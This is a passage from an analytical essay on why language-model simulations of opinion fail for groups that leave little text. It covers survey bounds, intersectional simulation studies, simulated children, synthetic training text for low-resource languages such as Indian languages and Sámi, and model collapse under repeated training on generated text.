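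If B is half the target population and supplies no documents, its importance weight is 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. An analyst who uses only the existing documents will report A's 30% and so assume, perhaps without noticing, that B thinks like A.

### Bounds without assumptions

The calculation that gave a range for B's non-writers also works when all of B is silent. Support in B can be anything from 0% to 100%, and each extreme gives one end of the range for the population. The table shows the results for a large and a small silent group, including those under stronger assumptions.

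| What the analyst assumes about B | B is half the population | B is 5% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% to 65% | 28.5% to 33.5% |
| Within 20 points of A | 20% to 40% | 29% to 31% |
| Same as another group, where support is 70% | 50% | 32% |
| Same as A | 30% | 30% |

Without assumptions about B's views, the range is as wide as B's share of the population. More documents from A make the 30% more precise but don't narrow the range. We can be sure that most people don't support the policy if B is 5% of the population, but not if B is half.

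In practice, groups that leave almost no text can be large. By the ITU's figures, 2 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 24%, are offline. If we knew that exactly 70% of people online supported something, but knew nothing about people offline, worldwide support could be anywhere from 53% to 77%.

The range for B itself runs from 0% to 100%, so any figure for B depends entirely on an assumption about which other people B resembles. That assumption may be reasonable, but in a language model's estimate it is unstated.

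### What a model returns

A poll with no respondents from B would leave a blank in the results table, but a language model will still produce a number for B because it assigns probabilities to the next token after any prompt.

Training does little to determine that number, because a context that never occurs in the corpus adds nothing to the training loss. The model's output there comes from what it learned in similar contexts, such as text by neighbouring groups or text that outsiders wrote about B.

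In the earlier example, 40 documents by members of A attribute a view of the policy to B, and 38 of them describe B as supporting it. If B's members wrote nothing, a perfect predictor would give 95% support when the prompt names B and about 30% when it doesn't. Averaging the two groups' answers equally would give an estimate of 62.5% for the whole population, when the true figure is 50%. Checking the estimate against the bounds wouldn't reveal the error, because 62.5% lies within the range of 15% to 65%.

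A reader can't tell from the 95% that B is missing. The figure measures how divided the opinions are, and it would be the same if 38,000 of 40,000 members of B had expressed support. The answer doesn't include an effective sample size.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), who found that models lean on partisan stereotypes, had models predict individual Americans' views on 30 policies and label their confidence in each prediction. GPT-4.1 nano labelled 43% of its predictions highly confident and got 81% of those right, compared with 70% of all its predictions. GPT-5 mini labelled 89% highly confident and got 72% of those right, compared with 70.5% overall. These figures cover all respondents together, so they don't show whether confidence drops for people the model has read little about.

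### Uncommon combinations

Testing a model requires real answers to compare with, so there is less evidence where the problem is worse. Kumagae and Kaneko, for example, tested only groups with at least 100 real respondents. The best-studied cases are people with an uncommon combination of common attributes, such as Black Republicans. There is plenty of text by and about each of the two larger groups, but much less by people who belong to both.

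Shor and colleagues conclude that models get substantially worse for groups that left almost no text, but their figures are mixed. They compared simulated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, with those of more than 17,000 people in a 2021 election survey. The simulated share in favour of a policy was off by an average of 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29.0 points for the 4,156 White Republicans, so the model was slightly more accurate for the rarer group on this measure. The error for all Democrats was 17.6 points, which suggests that party mattered more than rarity.

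Another column in the same table does support their conclusion. It appears to show how often the simulated majority was on the right side, which was 83% of issues for White Republicans and 50%, no better than chance, for Black Republicans. Both results can hold if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, because a 27-point error then puts the simulated majority on the wrong side more often.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, made a much larger comparison, with eight models and 15 Pew surveys. They measured error as the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers to match the real group. The error for Republican atheists was 27.7%, but 9.9 points of this came from sampling noise, because the survey reached few of them. The remaining 17.8% was below the average for typical groups. Across all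 groups, rare combinations of traits were no harder to simulate than common ones once the researchers removed this noise.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models also did badly on common combinations. Rennard and Xypolopoulos trace part of the problem to how models combine attributes. Suppose each group in our example has equal numbers of young and older people, and the older members of B wrote nothing.

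| Support for the policy | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 10% |
| Group B | 90% | no text |

One way to fill the gap is to assume that age makes the same difference in both groups. Older people in A are 40 points less supportive than young ones, so the estimate for older members of B is 90 − 40, or 50%. A model that used only the words "group B" would answer 90%, because young people wrote all of B's text, and one that used only "older" would answer 10%.

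Real opinions follow the additive pattern quite closely, at least in the American surveys that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used. They estimated the result for each pair of attributes by adding the real results for each attribute and subtracting the result for the whole population. The estimates were off by 6.2% of respondents on average, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o-mini's direct simulations. This kind of extrapolation works, though it uses real survey data and not a language model. It was also easier than filling a true gap, because the survey results for Black people and for Republicans already included Black Republicans.

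The models mostly behaved as if one of the two attributes weren't there. In 78% of cases, GPT-4o-mini's error for a pair was closer to its error for one of the attributes than to the sum of the two errors. In simulations, a model that always added the errors scored 40% on this test, and one that always dropped an attribute scored 84%. The other seven models scored between 75% and 81%, and asking a model to integrate both attributes didn't help. GPT-5.5 made errors about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's but dropped attributes just as often.

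The models also tended to drop race and religion, which have the strongest influence on real answers. Two families of open models already showed this tendency before post-training. A user who asks for older Black Republicans may therefore get answers closer to those of Republicans in general, and would have no way of noticing.

Shor and colleagues found that even the order of the attributes in a profile affects the estimate. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 200 profiles 100 times, shuffling the order of the details in each profile. Simulated support varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the policy. On one abortion question it ranged from 21% to 41%. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs of 200 profiles. Still, a group's actual opinions don't depend on the order in which its attributes are listed, so a user with no real answers to check against can at least shuffle the profiles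 and see whether the estimate changes.

### Simulated children

The corpus represents young children less directly than it does Black Republicans, because adults wrote most of the text about children. Companies and researchers still simulate children, for instance so that trainee teachers can practise on the simulations.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations between teachers and model-simulated pupils in the first, third and fifth grades (roughly ages 6 to 11). Each pupil had a written profile of what the child knew and which mistakes the child should make. They examined 130 conversations in which the model had departed from its profile. The simulated pupil used knowledge or methods that the profile ruled out in 37%, 67% and 55% of the departures in the three lessons. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil showed too much insight into its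 own thinking, for instance by recognising a mistake it was supposed to keep making. Because every conversation contained a departure, these figures don't show how often departures happen.

They then retested models in the situations where a simulated pupil had departed from its profile. GPT-5.3-chat, which had simulated the original third- and fifth-grade pupils, departed from the profile again in 62% of the subtraction cases and 22% of the science cases when it got only the teacher's last question. When it also got the preceding conversation, the rates rose to 70–90% for subtraction and 33–47% for science, depending on which of three formats the conversation was in. More capable models generally did better. More reasoning before each answer didn't help, and it slightly increased departures in longer conversations.

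Xu and colleagues point to the model's surplus knowledge, rather than the lack of children's writing, as the problem. The profile contained the information the model needed about the child, but the model still used what it had learned from adults. The researchers didn't test whether a model trained on more children's language would do better. If surplus knowledge is the cause, adding text by a missing group might help less than developers hope, especially when the group knows less than the people who wrote the corpus.

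Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to reveal, so the results don't carry over directly to polling. But opinions often depend on what people have heard of. A model simulating someone who has never read a newspaper may give an opinion on a trade agreement, with reasons, when the real person wouldn't know what the agreement was.

### New questions for familiar people

More encouragingly, Anthis and colleagues found three studies that tested models on material that couldn't have been in their training data, and the models did well in two of them.

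The largest is the study of 70 American survey experiments mentioned earlier, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The model's predictions had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the actual results, which corresponds to about 83% of the variation, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues report. For unpublished experiments, which the model can't have memorised, the correlation was 0.94. Members of the public who predicted the same results reached 0.84. Two versions of the older GPT-3 reached only 0.25 and −0.09, so the ability to extrapolate improved greatly between models.

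The experiments were new, but the participants were Americans from representative panels, a population that the training text describes better than almost any other. The predictions were much weaker for differences in an effect between groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnicities. They also tended to overstate the size of the effects, which doesn't lower a correlation. Anthis and colleagues add that nobody reported how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

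In another study, researchers used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019 and asked it to answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic as American liberals and conservatives would. The simulated views on vaccine mandates, masks and lockdowns matched the sides the two groups later took. This suggests that models can do more than repeat old polls when a new question divides the parties in a familiar way.

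In the third study, the model had to predict how much people would pay for products with unfamiliar features, such as toothpaste in flavours that nobody sells. It did badly, even after further training on survey answers about ordinary flavours. Knowing people's party or ideology is little help in predicting their taste in toothpaste, and an amount of money is harder to predict than which side a group will take.

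Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned a model on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, its predictions became 36% better aligned with people's answers. This result, too, is for new studies rather than new populations, and the method needs answers from people who take part in research.

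So the successes involve new questions about well-documented people, and they give little evidence about people missing from the text. The pandemic study suggests a way to test predictions about such people. A developer could remove everything written by some well-surveyed group from a training corpus, train a model on the rest and compare its answers about the group with the surveys. Mukherjee and colleagues did something similar when they left a continent's news out of training, but they tested how well the model predicted the news rather than the opinions of people there.

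## Filling gaps with text written by models

A developer who has too little text by group B can ask a language model to write more, which is cheap and already routine. According to *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), virtually all leading language models now train on some synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. Whether a new model can learn anything about B from such text depends on how the developer generates it.

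### Four ways to make the text

| Method | What the developer supplies | Where information about the group can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Documents in another language | Almost nowhere, unless the originals concern the group |
| Rewriting | Documents by the group | The original authors |
| Generating from local documents | Documents on local subjects | The documents' authors, who may be outsiders |
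| Generating from a persona | A short description of a person | The description and whatever the generator learned in training |

Rewriting keeps the content of a document and changes its form. In the example, a model could write 19 versions of each of B's 50 documents, which would give B as much text as A. A new model trained on these versions would probably memorise less than one trained on the same 50 documents repeated 19 times, but the opinions would still come from 50 people.

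In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used the other three methods to make about 540 billion tokens of text in ten Indian languages. Their figures show how much of each text the generator had to supply.

| Source of the text | Share of the corpus | Average words supplied | Average words generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web documents | 70% | 150 | 414 |
| Web documents in Indian languages | 12% | 186 | 460 |
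| Translation from English | 10% | 540 | 572 |
| Personas | 7% | 34 | 242 |

A translation is about as long as its original, so nearly all its content comes from the original. Here the originals were English texts written by another model. A persona is a one-line description, such as a young software engineer in Bangalore who codes all day and goes to the gym at night. That description doesn't include the engineer's politics, so any political opinion in the 200 words generated from it comes from the generator.

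Local documents supply more text, but people from outside the group may have written them. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 45 Wikipedia editions in Indigenous languages of the far north, only 7 of which had native speakers writing for them. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes two ways to produce content for new Welsh Wikipedia articles. Birthplaces and film lists come from Wikidata, a multilingual database, while ChatGPT summarises and translates other content from the English Wikipedia. With the second method, English-language editors chose which facts to include.

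### What generated text cannot add

Let T be some fact about a population, such as support for the policy in B. Let M be everything the generator learned in training plus any material the developer supplies, and let S be the generated text. The generator makes S from M and random numbers alone, so

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; M),

where I(T; S) measures how much knowing S reduces our uncertainty about T. This result is known as the data processing inequality. It means that generated text can't hold more information about a population than the generator and the supplied material already held.

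Suppose a generator has learned from B's 50 documents that support is 70%, with a chance error of about 6.5 points. It then writes 10,000 documents in the role of members of B. The share of supporters among them will be within about half a point of 70%, but the 70% is as uncertain as before. An analyst who mistook the new documents for real ones would report a chance error 14 times too small.

The generator may also be wrong about B. Suppose the developer adds 900 generated documents so that both groups have 950. If 70% of the new documents support the policy, the corpus shows the correct 50% support overall. But outsiders' writing about B could lead the generator to produce documents that support the policy 92% of the time, as in the earlier example. The corpus would then show 60% support overall and 91% in B.

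DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limit with speech in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*. They built synthetic voices from Bible recordings read only by men, so all their synthetic speech was in male voices, and generating more of it would not have added a female voice.

### Why it can help anyway

The inequality limits what the text can contain, not what a new model can learn from it. A large generator may have learned much that the new model's corpus lacks. A generator that learned school physics from English textbooks, for example, can write physics lessons in Telugu. Generated text can also make existing knowledge easier to learn, by spelling out the steps of a solution or stating the same fact in several ways.

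Grammar benefits too, because a few rules apply to thousands of sentences. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports on translation models trained on examples that a language model made from grammar books. The best model for Kalamang, a very small language of eastern Indonesia, learned to put adjectives and nouns in the right order for English. But when the input contained an unknown word, the model repeated other words or inserted unrelated content. *Learning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a similar limit in a system that splits words into their meaningful parts. Synthetic examples improved the system but could use only vocabulary already in the training set.

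So synthetic text may make a model much better at a language while its account of the speakers' opinions and customs remains the generator's.

### Synthetic text for Indian languages

Manoj and colleagues ran their generated text through a series of automatic filters. The first ones removed text that was in the wrong language, repetitive, offensive, too short or too long. A simple statistical model then filtered out improbable word sequences, and a classifier trained on another model's ratings filtered out low-quality text. The filters removed between 1.5% and 4.8% of the text, depending on how it was generated.

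They used the same failure rates to choose between methods:

- **Source language.** Documents in the target language led to fewer failures than English ones in all eight languages tested. In Gujarati, for example, the rate fell from 17.5% to 15.9%.
- **Instruction language.** Instructions in English worked better than instructions in the target language for five of the eight languages. In Gujarati, switching to Gujarati instructions raised the failure rate to 24.2%.
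- **Personas.** Personas written in Indian languages failed 1.5% of the time and English ones 1.9%. Pairing an English persona with a random document raised this to 14.4%.

These rates measure how often text passes the filters, and a fluent essay would pass even if it gave the Bangalore engineer opinions that few such engineers hold.

Their test for stereotypes, which comes closer to the question of opinion, measures how strongly the Hindi text associates words for a group, such as a caste or religion, with pleasant or unpleasant words. Caste stereotypes were strongest in the persona texts, where the generator supplies the most content. In textbook-style text, the religious stereotype was weaker than in the web documents behind it (an effect size of 1.14 against 1.43). A weaker stereotype is welcome in a textbook, but it also means that the generator changed the attitudes in its sources,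 so the generated text would be a less accurate guide to what the web authors thought.

Manoj and colleagues also trained billion-parameter models on the corpus. In one experiment, they continued training an existing model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. The Indian-language text came either from the web or from BhashaKritika. The two versions had nearly the same English scores. On six tests in Indian languages, the version trained on synthetic text scored about 1.4 points higher than the web version on two, was level on two, and scored 3.0 and 4.6 points lower on the other two.

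The other experiment simulates a language with little available text. The researchers trained a model from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text, then either repeated that text three more times or continued with synthetic text. The synthetic version scored higher on five of six tests, by at most 0.9 points. But both models scored close to chance, including 49.9% and 50.0% on a test with two possible answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about which text is better. The loss fell faster on synthetic text, but that may only mean that generated text is more regular and so easier to predict.

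Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) compared local sources with translation more directly in *UPDESH*. They made 9.5 million examples for fine-tuning models in 13 Indian languages. One part consists of reasoning problems translated from English, and the other of tasks that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles in each language. Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 32.0 on generating text when fine-tuned on the Wikipedia part alone and 1.8 when fine-tuned on the translated part alone.

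Chitale and colleagues conclude that generating from local sources beats simple translation. But the Wikipedia part also included practice at translating and summarising, the only skills the generation tests measured. On multiple-choice questions, the gap was much smaller, 59.2 against 56.8. They also concede that Wikipedia may miss undocumented customs and favour urban practices over rural ones.

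### Text that scores well and text that helps

Developers often use a language model to grade synthetic examples, then keep the best. In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) tested whether the highest-graded examples are the most useful. One model wrote news stories and positive, negative or neutral messages in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and a larger model graded them. For each language and task, five selection rules each kept 64 examples from the same pool. The researchers then trained a classifier on each set of 64 plus 64 real examples.

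| How the rule chose 64 examples | Label correct, according to the grader | Classifier's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 generated | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality grades | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Strict checks, then at random | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Strict checks, then ranked | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The rule with the most correct labels did no better than taking the first 64. The rank correlation between label correctness and the classifier's score averaged only 0.04 across the eight combinations of language and task.

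One reason may be that strict checks removed examples the classifier needed. Many more examples failed one of the checks in Amharic than in the other languages. On Amharic news, the strictest rule scored 0.105, compared with 0.286 for the first 64. Ha Xuan and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing one check at a time.

The study is small, with one run per setting. The scores are very low, and no speaker read the texts. In three of the eight combinations, nearly all the classifiers got the same score. Without those three, the correlation between the five rules' average correctness and average score rises to 0.50, although the rule with the most correct labels still scored lower than the one based on quality grades. I therefore think the result is a reason to test the trained model as well as the text, but it doesn't prove that grading is useless.

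Even unselected synthetic text helped. In the five remaining combinations, a classifier trained on only the 64 real examples scored 0.087, and adding the first 64 generated examples raised the score to 0.156.

### Nonsense that looks like Sámi

South Sámi, an Indigenous language of Norway and Sweden, has at most about 500 speakers. In October 2023, Wiechetek and colleagues, one of whom is a native speaker, ran a Guardian article through a machine translator from the University of Tartu. The article described protesters blocking a main road in Oslo to demand the removal of two wind farms that the Norwegian government had admitted violated human rights.

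The translator turned the campaigners into campaigns, left out the demand, and presented the government as a helper instead of the culprit. For the main road, it produced "åejviehaerniem", which starts with the word for "main" but has a meaningless second half. A speaker could tell that the text concerned Indigenous people, Oslo and wind power, but not what had happened. Most people who build such systems don't speak the language, so they can easily miss these errors.

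North Sámi has many more speakers, about 20,000, but the problem is similar. Pirinen and Wiechetek (2025), in *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages*, asked ChatGPT to correct 101 sentences. Only 17% of its corrections were right, compared with 58% for a checker built on hand-written rules, and some of ChatGPT's corrections were words that don't exist. *Towards a More Inclusive AI* (2024) gives sample output from a model trained on North Sámi alone, in which a sentence about dogs chasing balls in a park is followed by one about fish that had become a distinction. Newer models may do better, but a developer who doesn't speak North Sámi can't tell whether they do.

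Words invented by models aren't always plain errors. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) found that models translating into Irish coined words that followed the rules of Irish word formation, mostly in technical fields where fluent speakers also lack a term. Irish speakers adapt English words in much the same way.

Generated text also makes up a larger share of a small corpus. The South Sámi corpus has about 2 million words, so another 2 million words of machine translation online could make up half of the next model's training data. The same amount of English would make no noticeable difference to an English corpus.

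### Training on generated text again and again

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models can degrade when each trains on the previous model's output, an effect they call model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours in response to a prompt about church architecture.

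Rare content disappears first, and once it is gone, no later model can recover it. Suppose one document in 1,000 expresses some unusual view, and a perfect predictor writes 1,000 new documents to replace the originals. The chance that none of them expresses the view is 37%. This rises to about 73% after five such rounds and about 84% after ten.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the error stays below a fixed limit if developers keep the real text and add each new batch to it. In the example, support in the original corpus is 32%, with a chance error of 1.5 points. Ten rounds of replacement raise that error to about 4.9 points, because each round adds an error as large as the first. If each batch is added instead, the second makes up only half of the corpus, the third a third, and so on, so the chance error never exceeds 1.9 points.

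Keeping the real text is less effective against errors that are always in the same direction, such as the shift from 70% to 77% support in B caused by sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows what happens if developers repeat this.

| Support in B | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each batch replaces the last | 70% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| Each batch joins the real text | 70% | 74% | 78% | 81% |

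Adding to the real text slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved a related result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). In a regression model, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can keep the error from falling as the training set grows.

More recent work on small languages and dialects has had similar results. DeRenzi and colleagues found that 250 hours of real Hausa speech plus 250 synthetic hours trained a speech recogniser as well as 500 real hours did. Their best results came from adding between 450 and 993 synthetic hours to all 579 real hours. For Dholuo, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, synthetic speech helped on some tests but not others.

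Narrowing can also occur in a single round. In a side experiment in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026), a model trained on synthetic Korean dialects produced regional differences only 31% as large as those in human text. The study of conversations between children and adults found that generated dialogue matched the vocabulary of real dialogue but had far fewer broken-off and fragmentary sentences. Fine-tuning a small model on examples made from real dialogues brought it closer to human speech, but this again required new material from people.

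### What speakers can check

Speakers can catch much of what the filters miss. DeRenzi and colleagues asked native-speaking linguists to rate generated sentences in ten African languages for naturalness, grammar, real words and agreement with an English translation. In eight of the languages, the sentences averaged more than 5 out of 7 for naturalness. But the reviewers' ratings were not consistent enough, and the team concluded that it needed a better procedure.

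A model is a poor substitute for these reviewers. Chitale and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings matched those of native speakers 96% to 98% of the time on whether text was toxic, but only 45% to 60% of the time on qualities such as fluency. Automatic measures do sometimes agree with human reviewers, though. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a Tagalog speaker who didn't know which model had written each text gave higher marks for cultural accuracy to the models that scored higher on the paper's automatic measure.

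Speakers can also notice when a correct text takes an outsider's view. Wiechetek and colleagues asked ChatGPT where the South Sámi area is, and it listed regions of Norway and Sweden. They wrote the answer they wanted, which begins with the area's 16 reindeer-herding communities and its dialects.

Some communities have turned such checks into rules. Norwegian Bokmål Wikipedia now lets administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that people haven't edited and checked enough, according to Wikimedia Norge's *The Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Other communities may not want AI-generated text at all. *Kakugo* (2026), which describes a cheap way to build small models for such languages, warns that some people see automating their language without their involvement as a form of colonialism, and recommends working with the community.

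Reviewers usually read one text at a time, so they can't easily see whether the mix of opinions is right. If 92 of 100 generated documents by "members of B" support the policy, a reviewer from B could find every one of them believable, since real members hold both views. Even a reviewer who counted the supporting documents could compare the total only with a personal impression of B. Reviewers are also a selected group. The 15 native speakers who rated text for Chitale and colleagues were all graduates, and none was over 50.

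Detecting that error requires answers from members of B themselves, and a random sample of 100 would easily be enough to tell 70% from 92%.
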